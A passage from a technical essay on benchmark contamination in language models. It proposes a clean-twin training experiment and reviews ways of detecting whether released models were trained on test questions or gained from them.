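The experiment needs unpublished questions, because the clean twin may otherwise have seen them on the web. For a similar comparison, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, accepted a model as clean only if three detection methods found no sign that it had trained on any of their five benchmarks. But a model might pass all three after light exposure. One of the benchmarks, RepliQA, is safer because its questions are about invented entities and it came out too late for any of the models to have trained on it.

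The researchers should sort the questions into families of related questions and treat all members of a family alike, because training on one question can teach the model the answer to another. For example, Bordt and colleagues found an ARC-Easy question about what waves transfer to a toy boat and an MMLU question about what a wave transfers, and the answer to both is energy.

Both models start from the same random weights and train on the same text in the same order, apart from the inserted questions. Wei and colleagues kept the order nearly identical in their Hubble models by placing each inserted text between two ordinary documents and trimming the sequence back to its original length.

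The twins must also be good enough at the task to use what they learn. This was a weakness of the Hubble experiment in which training on reworded MMLU questions did not help with the originals. Its models had trained on 100 billion tokens, and in a general evaluation the 8-billion-parameter model trained on that many scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model of the same size trained on 500 billion tokens scored 54%, but Wei and colleagues did not run the experiment on models trained for that long.

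Starting both twins from a partly trained open model would take less compute than training a capable one from scratch. Bordt and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B, and Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for such experiments on OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. But an experiment that starts this way can't test exposure early in training.

### What the exposed model sees

The researchers randomly assign each family of questions to an arm, a group that receives the same treatment. Questions in the control arm never appear in training. In the other arms, the training data contains the question alone, the question with its answer, the question with a worked solution, or a reworded question with its answer. The clean twin's training data contains none of this material.

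If leaking only the questions raises a model's score, the model can't have remembered the answers from the leak. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, found that this can happen, at least in very small models. Their models trained without the leaked data correctly classified the sentiment of 48.3% of the sentences in SST-2. Models that had seen the sentences without labels reached 54.9%, and models that had also seen the prompts and labels reached 51.0%. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, scores rose more when the leak included the answers than when it included only the text. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied translation and found that leaking both a sentence and its translation raised scores much more reliably than leaking either one alone.

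Each kind of leak then needs testing at several doses and times. Four kinds of leak, each with 1, 8 or 64 copies placed in either the first or the last quarter of training, make 24 arms. If each arm and the control arm have 1,000 questions of about 100 tokens, the copies total about 58 million tokens, or 0.06% of a run of 100 billion. The Hubble insertions took up 0.08% of such a run without harming the models' general abilities. The arms with 64 late copies also check the recitation tests. If the model can't recite even those questions, the tests are probably too weak.

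Finally, both twins go through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without any of the test questions. The researchers take every measurement before and after each stage, because later training can bring back a gap in scores and might also restore a model's ability to reproduce the questions' wording.

### What to measure

Before training, the researchers must decide which parts of a benchmark item count as reproduction if the model outputs them. If the answer counted, every correct response, such as "8 euros", would be a reproduction by definition. The wording of the question, the wrong options and the worked solution are better choices.

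For each question, the researchers give the model the preceding text, check whether greedy decoding produces an exact or near copy of the rest, and calculate the probability of the exact continuation. They run the same tests on the clean twin. Since the twin was not trained on the questions, its successes show how often a model can complete them by guessing. Testing both models on identical questions gives the closest possible match between the test and its control.

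The experiment needs to measure accuracy on four sets of questions: the originals, reworded versions, versions with changed numbers, and a separate test of the same skill. The separate test must not be derived from the leaked questions. GSMPlus, which *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* used as its separate test, would not qualify, because its questions are edited from GSM8K and a model might do better on them by remembering the originals.

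If the gain disappears when the numbers change, that would suggest the model remembered answers. If the gain survives the change, that would suggest it remembered a method. If the gain extends to the separate test, that would suggest it learned something more general.

Rewording can change a question's difficulty, so the researchers should compare the twins on each version rather than compare versions within one model. Overall scores can mislead here. Suppose a clean model answers the first two of five questions correctly, and a contaminated model answers the last two correctly after rewording. Both score 40%, although they agree on only one question. Sun and colleagues therefore compare results question by question:

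fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result before and after rewording

resistance = share of reworded questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result

One study tested 20 ways of altering benchmarks on ten models. None was significantly more resistant to contamination across all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged, so a reworded test can't replace the clean twin.

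The marking program also needs checking. Schaeffer and colleagues found that widely used evaluation software accepted only about 70% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions, so even a perfect recitation would often have been marked wrong. They helped fix the fault.

### Why unrecited questions are a biased sample

The questions that the exposed model fails to recite tend to be longer or more difficult than those it recites. This complicates testing whether the exposed model does better than the control arm on the unrecited questions alone.

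Suppose an arm has 500 short questions and 500 long ones, and a clean model answers 70% of the short questions and 30% of the long ones correctly. Exposure adds 10 points to both rates. The exposed model recites 400 of the short questions and 100 of the long ones, which leaves 100 short and 400 long. It answers 80% of the remaining short questions and 40% of the remaining long ones correctly, or 48% overall. A clean model would score 50% on the control arm, which has equal numbers of short and long questions, so exposure would appear to have lowered the score by 2 points when it had added 10.

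Scoring the clean twin on the same 500 unrecited questions corrects for their difficulty. The twin would get 38%, which gives the correct advantage of 10 points. However, the researchers would still have chosen the questions based on the exposed model's output. If random variation in training left that model weak on some questions, it may both fail to recite them and answer them wrongly, so the comparison would understate the gain.

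Sceptics could also object that the model would have recited many of the remaining questions with a different prompt. This objection is plausible in an arm where the model recited half of the questions.

A better approach is to look for whole arms in which the exposed model recites no more than the clean twin, and test for a gain there. This includes every question in the arm, so it avoids selecting questions by outcome. A few successful recitations do not invalidate the comparison. If the model recites 1.2% of an arm and gains 4 points on it, the recited questions can account for at most 1.2 points, even if exposure turned every one of them from wrong to right, so at least 2.8 points must come from the other questions.

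The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference in recitation they will ignore. If an arm is small, they could fail to find a significant difference just because it had too few questions.

### Gains that spread to the control arm

Training on some questions can improve a model's performance on others from the same benchmark, including those in the control arm. A comparison within the exposed model then misses part of the gain. Suppose the clean twin scores 50% on both arms, and the exposed model scores 58% on an exposed arm and 53% on the control arm. The difference within the exposed model is 5 points, but exposure added 8. The clean twin makes it possible to separate the two parts:

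total gain = exposed model's score on the arm − clean twin's score on the arm

spillover = exposed model's score on the control arm − clean twin's score on the control arm

item-specific gain = total gain − spillover

This is a form of difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Lesci and colleagues used it to estimate memorisation.

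Wei and colleagues found an extreme case of leakage in ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words. Many of its items share a first sentence, and random assignment put some of these in the inserted group and others in the never-inserted group. The exposed models answered more than half of the never-inserted items correctly, while the clean models answered almost none. Without the clean models for comparison, the exposed models would have looked good at the task. Assigning all items with the same first sentence to the same group would have prevented this leak.

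Spillover can also be negative. On WinoGrande, the exposed Hubble models did worse than the clean ones on questions that neither had seen. In that case, a comparison within the exposed model would exaggerate the advantage.

Spillover is also a problem when one model is trained on every arm. Suppose an arm with one early copy shows no extra recitation but gains 3 points, and the control arm gains 3 points too. The model may have learned the skill from worked solutions that it saw 64 times and may be able to recite. The gain would then depend on text the model can reproduce, though not on the text of the questions where it improved.

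A second stage can rule this out. The researchers pick a promising arm from the first run and train new models with only that kind of exposure. If these models score higher than their clean twins but recite no more on any of the inserted questions, a recitable leak cannot explain the gain. The second stage also guards against chance findings, because with 24 arms and a 5% significance level, about one arm in the first run would show a significant change even if exposure had no effect.

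### How many questions each arm needs

Accuracy on a limited number of questions varies by chance, so a small gain requires a large arm. To compare two arms of equal size, the usual formula is:

questions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ gain²

Here p is the accuracy without exposure. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the experiment would detect a real gain of this size four times out of five. At 50% accuracy, where the required number is largest, a 2-point gain needs:

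7.84 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 9,800 questions per arm

With 1,000 questions, the smallest gain the experiment could reliably detect is about 6 points.

An experiment of that size could miss the effects that matter most here. Bordt and colleagues left single copies out of their main experiments because one copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within their margin of error. A gain without recitation is also most likely after light exposure.

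Existing benchmarks are too small for a large experiment. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, and about 9,600 remained after Bordt and colleagues filtered out near duplicates, too few for even one arm of 9,800. The researchers would probably have to generate questions with a program. Generated questions tend to follow templates, which makes spillover more likely and the clean twin more important.

The twin can also reduce the number of questions required, because both models answer the same ones. If d is the share of questions on which one twin is right and the other wrong, an item-specific gain needs approximately:

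questions per arm = 7.84 × 2 × d ÷ gain²

Detecting a 2-point gain takes 7,840 questions per arm if the twins disagree on 20% of the questions, and 19,600 if they disagree on half. Including the clean twin reduces the number of questions needed only when the disagreement is below 25%, but the experiment needs it to measure spillover in any case.

### Repeated runs and cost

Using more questions does not remove the variation between training runs. Jiang and colleagues trained each of their small models three times, and the clean version's accuracy on SST-2 had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, almost as large as the 2.7 points that the labelled examples appeared to add.

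Suppose the standard deviation is only 1 point. The difference between one exposed model and one clean model has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a 2-point gain could easily be chance, however many questions there are. Averaging over five pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.6 points. Some of the variation affects all arms of a model equally, so it cancels out in the item-specific gain but remains in the total gain. Lesci and colleagues point out that an average over training runs describes a type of model, not a particular model. That suits an experiment about what can happen, but the result would not show what happened in a specific released model.

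The experiment would take 12 training runs, one pair for the first stage and five pairs for the second. In the Hubble project, training on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 processor hours on A100 graphics processors for a 1-billion-parameter model and 7,620 for an 8-billion-parameter model. At the larger size, 12 such runs would take about 91,000 processor hours, compared with about 200,000 for the whole Hubble project. If compute grows in proportion to the amount of text, 12 runs of 500 billion tokens would take about 457,000 hours, which is a strong reason to start from an open model that can already do the task.

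Putting all the arms in one model saves a great deal of computing time. At the larger size, training a separate model once for each of the 24 arms, plus a clean one, would take about 190,000 hours. But arms that share a model may affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose checking for this beforehand with short continued-pretraining runs. They found little interaction among the ten experiments in their run, but the method detected known dependencies between benchmarks. Arms made of questions from the same benchmark are even more alike, so the second stage would still be necessary.

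### What each result would mean

The table shows what the main results would mean for the two arguments from a failed reproduction. "Recitation rises" means the exposed model recites more of an arm than its clean twin.

| Result | "It can't recite the test, so it wasn't trained on it" | "It can't recite the test, so it gained nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| An arm's score rises, but recitation does not | Fails for this kind of exposure | Fails |
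| Scores rise only in arms where recitation also rises | Fails for any arm where recitation does not rise | Holds for these models, except for gains too small to detect |
| Recitation rises in every exposed arm | Gains support if the model recites most of each arm | Remains untested |
| Recitation rises in an arm, but its score does not | Not affected | Not affected |
| A score rises without recitation, but only after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | Fails for this kind of exposure | Fails for finished models |
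| The control arm gains as much as the exposed arms | Depends on recitation in each arm | Depends on the second stage |

One well-replicated arm showing the first result would be enough to refute the claim that a model must be able to recite a test to benefit from it. It would not show how often models benefit without being able to recite the test in practice. The second result would be harder to generalise, because a larger model, a different kind of question or a longer reinforcement learning stage might still produce a gain without recitation.

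The third result is unlikely for light exposure, because models often fail to recite texts that appeared only once in their training data. The fourth would be evidence against scoring methods that treat every recited answer as undeserved.

In the last case, the control arm's gain shows that the model learned something it could apply to new questions. If the gain persists in the second stage, where the model cannot recite any of the inserted questions, exposure raised the score through something other than recitable memory of the test.

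### What existing experiments lack

Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each dose so that one dose could not affect another. They call the alternative, mixing doses in one run, "cheaper but messier". But they trained each model only once, and the cost limited them to models too weak to solve the problems unaided. They also inserted the whole test, so the exposed models had no unseen test problems to serve as a control.

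Mixing doses in one run, as Bordt and colleagues did, provides that control arm and makes larger models feasible to test. Their main comparisons were within the exposed model, although they used a clean model to check for spillover. They inserted every question in its original wording with its correct answer, so they could not compare different kinds of leak.

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* compared capable models with counterparts trained without the leaked benchmarks. However, it had no control arm drawn from those benchmarks, did not repeat its runs and did not test for recitation. It also started from Qwen and Gemma models, whose developers have not released the training data. If these models had already seen GSM8K, the experiment measured the effect of five more copies rather than the effect of first exposure.

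In translation experiments on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, Kocyigit and colleagues varied which part of the test data leaked into training, when it leaked and how many copies were included. The leaks raised the larger models' scores by up to 30 points on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. But a model can get a high BLEU score by reproducing the reference, so this task is unsuitable for separating advantage from reproduction.

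*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* measured recall and sensitivity to rewording on MMLU in six released models. DeepSeek-R1 recited nothing word for word but could partly reconstruct many items, and rewording hardly changed its accuracy. Without an otherwise identical model trained without MMLU for comparison, these results can't show whether exposure raised its score.

The Hubble models come closest to the proposed design, with the number of copies of each example assigned at random and clean versions of the same models. Wei and colleagues aimed for more than 1,000 examples at both zero copies and one copy, and used fewer at the highest copy counts, where the effects are larger. The main gaps are that they trained each version only once, inserted no questions without answers and none with worked solutions, and tested word-for-word completion only on text other than benchmark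 questions.

The Hubble results suggest that benchmark scores can rise with fewer copies than exact reproduction requires. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a benchmark question was sometimes enough to raise accuracy. For Wikipedia passages, four copies raised the probability that the 8-billion-parameter model assigned to the text, but did not significantly increase exact reproduction, which began to rise only at 16 copies. However, this test required 100 tokens of exact text, and a benchmark question is often much shorter and easier to complete. Running a completion test on the inserted benchmark questions, using both the exposed and the clean Hubble models, would make the comparison fair without any new training.

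## What can be tested on a released model

People who evaluate a released model can rarely retrain it without the benchmark, but they can look for signs that the questions were in its training data, or compare its benchmark score with its score on other questions.

### Training data and dates

If a developer publishes all of a model's training data, outsiders can search it for the benchmark. A thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence that the data held no exact copy, though it may have held reworded copies. Different searches are hard to compare. *Excess Separability* points out that two well-known searches, one of GPT-3's training data and one of the web collection C4, matched word sequences of different lengths and prepared the text differently.

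Where the training data is secret, some testers search the web instead. In March 2026, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reported an audit of nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The auditors entered the start of each question into a search engine and flagged the question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. These questions were available for training, but the search doesn't show that any developer trained a model on them.

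The audit also estimates how much the flagged questions raised scores:

estimated gain = accuracy × share flagged × 0.4

For science and technology subjects, this gives 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4, or 5.4 percentage points. This figure was calculated without comparing scores on flagged and unflagged questions. The formula gives a gain whenever some of the questions are on the web, even if no model benefited from them, so the figure is not evidence of an advantage.

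Dates can show that a model was not exposed to a question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, so a question first written in June should be new to it. But stated cutoffs are not always strict. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of text from after its cutoff. For a question older than the cutoff, the date shows only that exposure was possible.

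### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues devised a test that needs neither the training data nor new questions. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order, and a model that was not trained on the benchmark's file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other. The tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole list in its published order and in many random orders. If the model was not exposed to the file, the chance that the published order scores higher than all of 99 shuffled ones is 1 in 100.

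*Excess Separability* considers this the most statistically careful of the tests that work without the training data. But it detects only exposure to the benchmark as a file, so it misses questions that leaked one at a time, reworded or in another format. The benchmark's order must also be arbitrary, because a model might assign a higher probability to a list sorted by topic than to a shuffled one, even if it had never seen the sorted list.

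### Membership inference

Membership inference, or guessing from a measure such as perplexity whether a model saw a text, worked well in Sela's experiments, where fine-tuning on the questions came just before the test. It works much less well on pretraining text. According to *Excess Separability*, Duan and colleagues tried the usual methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the methods did barely better than chance. They attribute this to the size of the training data, most of which the models saw about once, and to near copies that make seen and unseen text hard to tell apart.

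Some studies reported better results because their seen and unseen texts came from different periods. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, show examples from one such comparison, in which the seen texts date from before 2017 and the unseen ones from after the start of 2023. One unseen text begins with a referendum on 6 February 2023. Anybody could sort such texts correctly by the dates in them, without using the model.

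Examining a model's internal activations, which requires access to its weights, has not yet provided a reliable way to tell whether it was trained on a benchmark. *Excess Separability* trained a simple classifier on these activations and corrected for differences between the two sets of texts. Its only apparently significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 after accounting for uncertainty in the correction. The method also found no evidence of exposure in models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately trained on benchmark questions.

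Zhang and colleagues argue that even a better method could not prove exposure, because nobody can know its false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = probability that the test flags the text when the model was trained without it

Measuring this rate would require many models trained without the text but otherwise like the one under test, and outsiders don't have even one.

Testers usually measure how often the method flags other texts that the model has not seen. This rate can differ greatly from the false-positive rate for a particular question, which is how often the method would flag that question in models trained without it. Suppose that, through chance differences in training, half of all models trained without a certain question would still predict its text very well, but none would predict any other unseen question well. A method that flags well-predicted questions would then have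 a false-positive rate of 50% for this question, but a tester who tried it on the other unseen questions would measure a rate of 0%.

Zhang and colleagues accept a test in which the author of a text chose part of it at random before publishing. In their example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to every article. The tester ranks all possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to them, and counts the model as exposed if the real one is among the top k. If the model never saw the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so:

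false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible numbers

If there are a billion possible numbers and k is 1,000, the rate is at most one in a million. Canary strings allow the same kind of test. Benchmark designers could also write 1,000 equally natural versions of a word problem with different prices, publish one at random and keep the others secret.

Most existing benchmarks have no such secret versions. The matched controls that Cooper and colleagues use give a valid false-positive rate only if the text under test is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Using questions written after the benchmark as controls does not guarantee this. Questions that the designers held back at random come closer to meeting the condition, but Zhang and colleagues point out that people write about published texts. A model could learn about the published questions from those discussions and rank them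 above the held-back ones without having trained on the questions themselves.

Extracting a long enough passage from a model can show that the model was trained on it, because a model that had never seen the passage would almost never produce it. For a benchmark already in circulation, a successful reproduction is therefore better evidence of exposure than a suspiciously high probability assigned to the benchmark's text.

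### Why absence is harder to prove

A tester can prove exposure with a result that would be very unlikely without it. Proving absence is harder, because the result would have to be very unlikely after any kind of exposure, including a single early copy, a paraphrase or a translation, and the tester would have to know how often the method detects each one. Membership inference can barely detect text that appeared once in training, so a negative result, like a failed completion test, barely changes the odds of exposure. If later training has overwritten every trace of a question, no test of the model's behaviour can detect that the model was trained on it.

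A developer's own training log is not conclusive either. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, 2023) forged logs for small image models, and the logs passed verification even though they left out an item the models had trained on.

### Comparing scores on old and new questions

A tester can look for an advantage without knowing whether the model was exposed to the benchmark. *ConStat* compares a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a reference benchmark, which may be a reworded version, a set of newly generated questions or a different test of the same skill. Because the two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, the method also uses other models' scores on both.

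In the paper's illustration, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the reference benchmark. The tester ranks the other models on each benchmark separately, pairs the best score on one with the best score on the other, the second best with the second best, and so on, and fits a smooth curve through the pairs. On this curve, 60% on the reference benchmark corresponds to 37% on the original. The excess is:

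72% − 37% = 35 percentage points

Subtracting the model's two scores would have given an excess of only 12 points, because the reference benchmark is much easier. To see whether chance could explain the excess, the tester repeats the calculation many times with random selections of questions and other models. In the illustration, the p-value is 0.01%. A second model also scores 72% on the original, but its reference score predicts 68%, and the remaining 4 points are within the margin of error.

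*ConStat* tested its method on 61 models fine-tuned on half of a benchmark, in either the original wording or a reworded version. The other half was used to measure the true size of the excess. With newly generated questions as the reference, the method detected all but one of the models, and its estimates of the excess were close to the true values. The model it missed had an excess of about 5 points, so the method could also miss the small gains that light exposure in pretraining produces.

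An excess can have causes other than a leak. The small model Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its results on MathQA predicted. *ConStat* tentatively attributes this to the format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires it to pick an option immediately.

The choice of reference benchmark also determines which gains a tester can detect. None of the 20 reference models did significantly worse than expected on reworded questions. But Llama 3 70B had an excess of 6.6 points on ARC-Challenge, and Mistral 7B an excess of 8.3 points on GSM8K, when compared against newly generated questions, and a tester who only reworded the questions would have missed both.

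A small excess does not show that a model gained nothing. If all the reference models had the same advantage, it would be built into the curve and wouldn't appear as excess. If a model learned a method from exposure that also helps on the reference benchmark, both scores would rise and the excess would stay small. The excess therefore roughly measures test-specific gain relative to other models. Because it doesn't depend on recitation, it can reveal a gain in a model that fails every completion test.

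### Before and after the cutoff

In 2023, Roberts and colleagues used training cutoffs to look for an advantage in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. They tested the models on Codeforces programming problems published between 2010 and 2023, and counted how often public code on GitHub mentioned each problem.

A model could score lower on newer problems simply because they are harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore asked whether GPT-4 did better on widely mentioned problems than on equally difficult ones with fewer mentions. It did for problems from before the cutoff, where each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions was associated with a 4.5% rise in the odds that GPT-4's code passed a test. They found no such link for later problems. This pattern would be expected if GPT-4 had learned from copies of the older problems, but they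 cannot exclude other causes. Newer problems had also had less time to collect mentions.

They tested recall by giving the models a problem's ID and asking for its title. The models did no better on widely mentioned problems. As in the translation experiments, likely exposure was linked to GPT-4's scores but not to its recall. The evidence is weaker here, because recalling a title from an ID is a different task from continuing the text of a problem.

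### DeepSeek-R1 in the MMLU audit

The MMLU audit in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* also measured recall in six models. Each model had to supply a hidden wrong option in one test and a word missing from the question in another. DeepSeek-R1 never gave the exact text in either test, while the other five supplied 13 to 21% of the options and 50 to 62% of the words. Yet R1's reply shared at least half its wording with the hidden option for 76.6% of the questions, far more than any other model's.

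On a separate set of 100 questions, R1 answered 29.2% correctly in the original wording and 33.3% after paraphrasing. It answered 26.0% correctly when the questions described their main subjects instead of naming them. The audit concludes that R1 had stored the content of MMLU without its exact wording.

The accuracy figures give little support to this conclusion. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, and with 100 questions the margin of error around 29.2% is about 9 points, so the model may have been guessing. A model that guesses will do equally well however the question is worded.

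A marking fault could explain all of R1's results. R1 writes long passages of reasoning before it answers. If the marking program compared the whole reply with the hidden option, it would never find an exact match but would often find most of the option's words somewhere in the reply. If it also failed to find R1's final answers, accuracy would fall towards the guessing rate or below, even though R1 was developed from DeepSeek-V3, which got 67.7% of the same questions right. Reading a few dozen of the raw replies would show whether this happened.

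Even if the marking was correct, the partial matches need a better control than the audit's random baseline of 5%. If the visible options are "statement I only", "statement II only" and "both statements", a model can guess that the hidden one is "neither statement". Running the same test on new questions would show how often models guess the hidden option without exposure.

The paraphrases have a similar problem. GPT-4o wrote them and scored 9 points higher on them than on the originals. *ConStat* warns that questions a model generates are probably easier for that model.

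Suppose a better audit found the same pattern in a model with 85% accuracy. Stable scores under rewording would be good evidence against a large advantage tied to the exact wording. But they would not distinguish a model that had never seen MMLU from one that had gained from reworded or translated copies, because that gain can also survive rewording.

### What developers check themselves

Developers can search their own training data and remove benchmark questions before they train a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three filters:

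- The first removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark.
- The second, for longer items, removed documents with more than a 40% overlap with a benchmark in sequences of 20 tokens.
- The third removed documents that contained canary strings.

Staff then searched the remaining data for fragments of the benchmarks, and found little contamination for many of them.

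The thresholds let some benchmark material through. For example, a forum page with a single exact question and its answer would pass the first filter. Anthropic reports that reworded questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, stayed in the data, along with official solutions and model-written answers.

Anthropic saw a possible sign of memorisation when Claude gave the correct answer to a problem about the divisors of 2025 despite an error in its working. The task was to find a probability as a fraction in lowest terms, then add the numerator and the denominator. Claude arrived at 27,903/32,768, whose terms add up to 60,671, but gave the sum as 237. It had mistakenly subtracted the empty set from a count that already excluded it. Without that step, the fraction would have been 27,904/32,768, or 109/128, whose terms in lowest form add up to 237.

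This may be a case of a released model gaining an advantage without recitation, since Claude produced the right answer without repeating a leaked solution. But Anthropic does not report whether the model could recite the question when prompted. In its account of the filters, it also gives no AIME score that excludes the suspected questions. Rescoring without them would need no retraining and could change the result noticeably, because a year's AIME has only 30 questions, each worth about 3.3 percentage points. The suspected questions might be easier or harder than the rest, so the developer should also rescore other models on the same subset.

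Developers can disclose exposure that outsiders would struggle to prove. Anthropic first stated that the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 included only the public training tasks from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. It then corrected this, because the data had also included the public test tasks. It replaced a chart of public test scores with one showing scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

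Models with web search can also look up the answers during a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a blocklist of web pages for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added a blocklist for BrowseComp, which tests web research. Blocking pages during a test does not remove what a model learned from them in training.

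### Testing a model without showing the developer the questions

Designers can keep a benchmark private, but testing a commercial model on it usually means sending the questions to the developer's computers. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a way to avoid this. Isaac, Messing and Lum work at Google, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, supplied the pilot's model.

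*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a cloud computer where the chips encrypt everything in memory. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which both sides check. The developer then sends in the model's weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results without revealing the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer.

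In the pilot, the research institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that an earlier trial, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. OpenMined, a non-profit, developed the software for both trials.

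The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, and AVERI knowingly accepted this. The protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against a user, and in the pilot the cloud provider was also the company whose model was being tested. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI also could not inspect all the code that ran Gemini, because some of it was proprietary.

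An evaluator who writes new questions and uses them only in double-blind tests does not have to infer from a model's behaviour whether the model has seen them. But a double-blind test cannot remove questions already in a model's training data, stop a developer from training on similar tasks, or protect against leaks by the people who write the questions.
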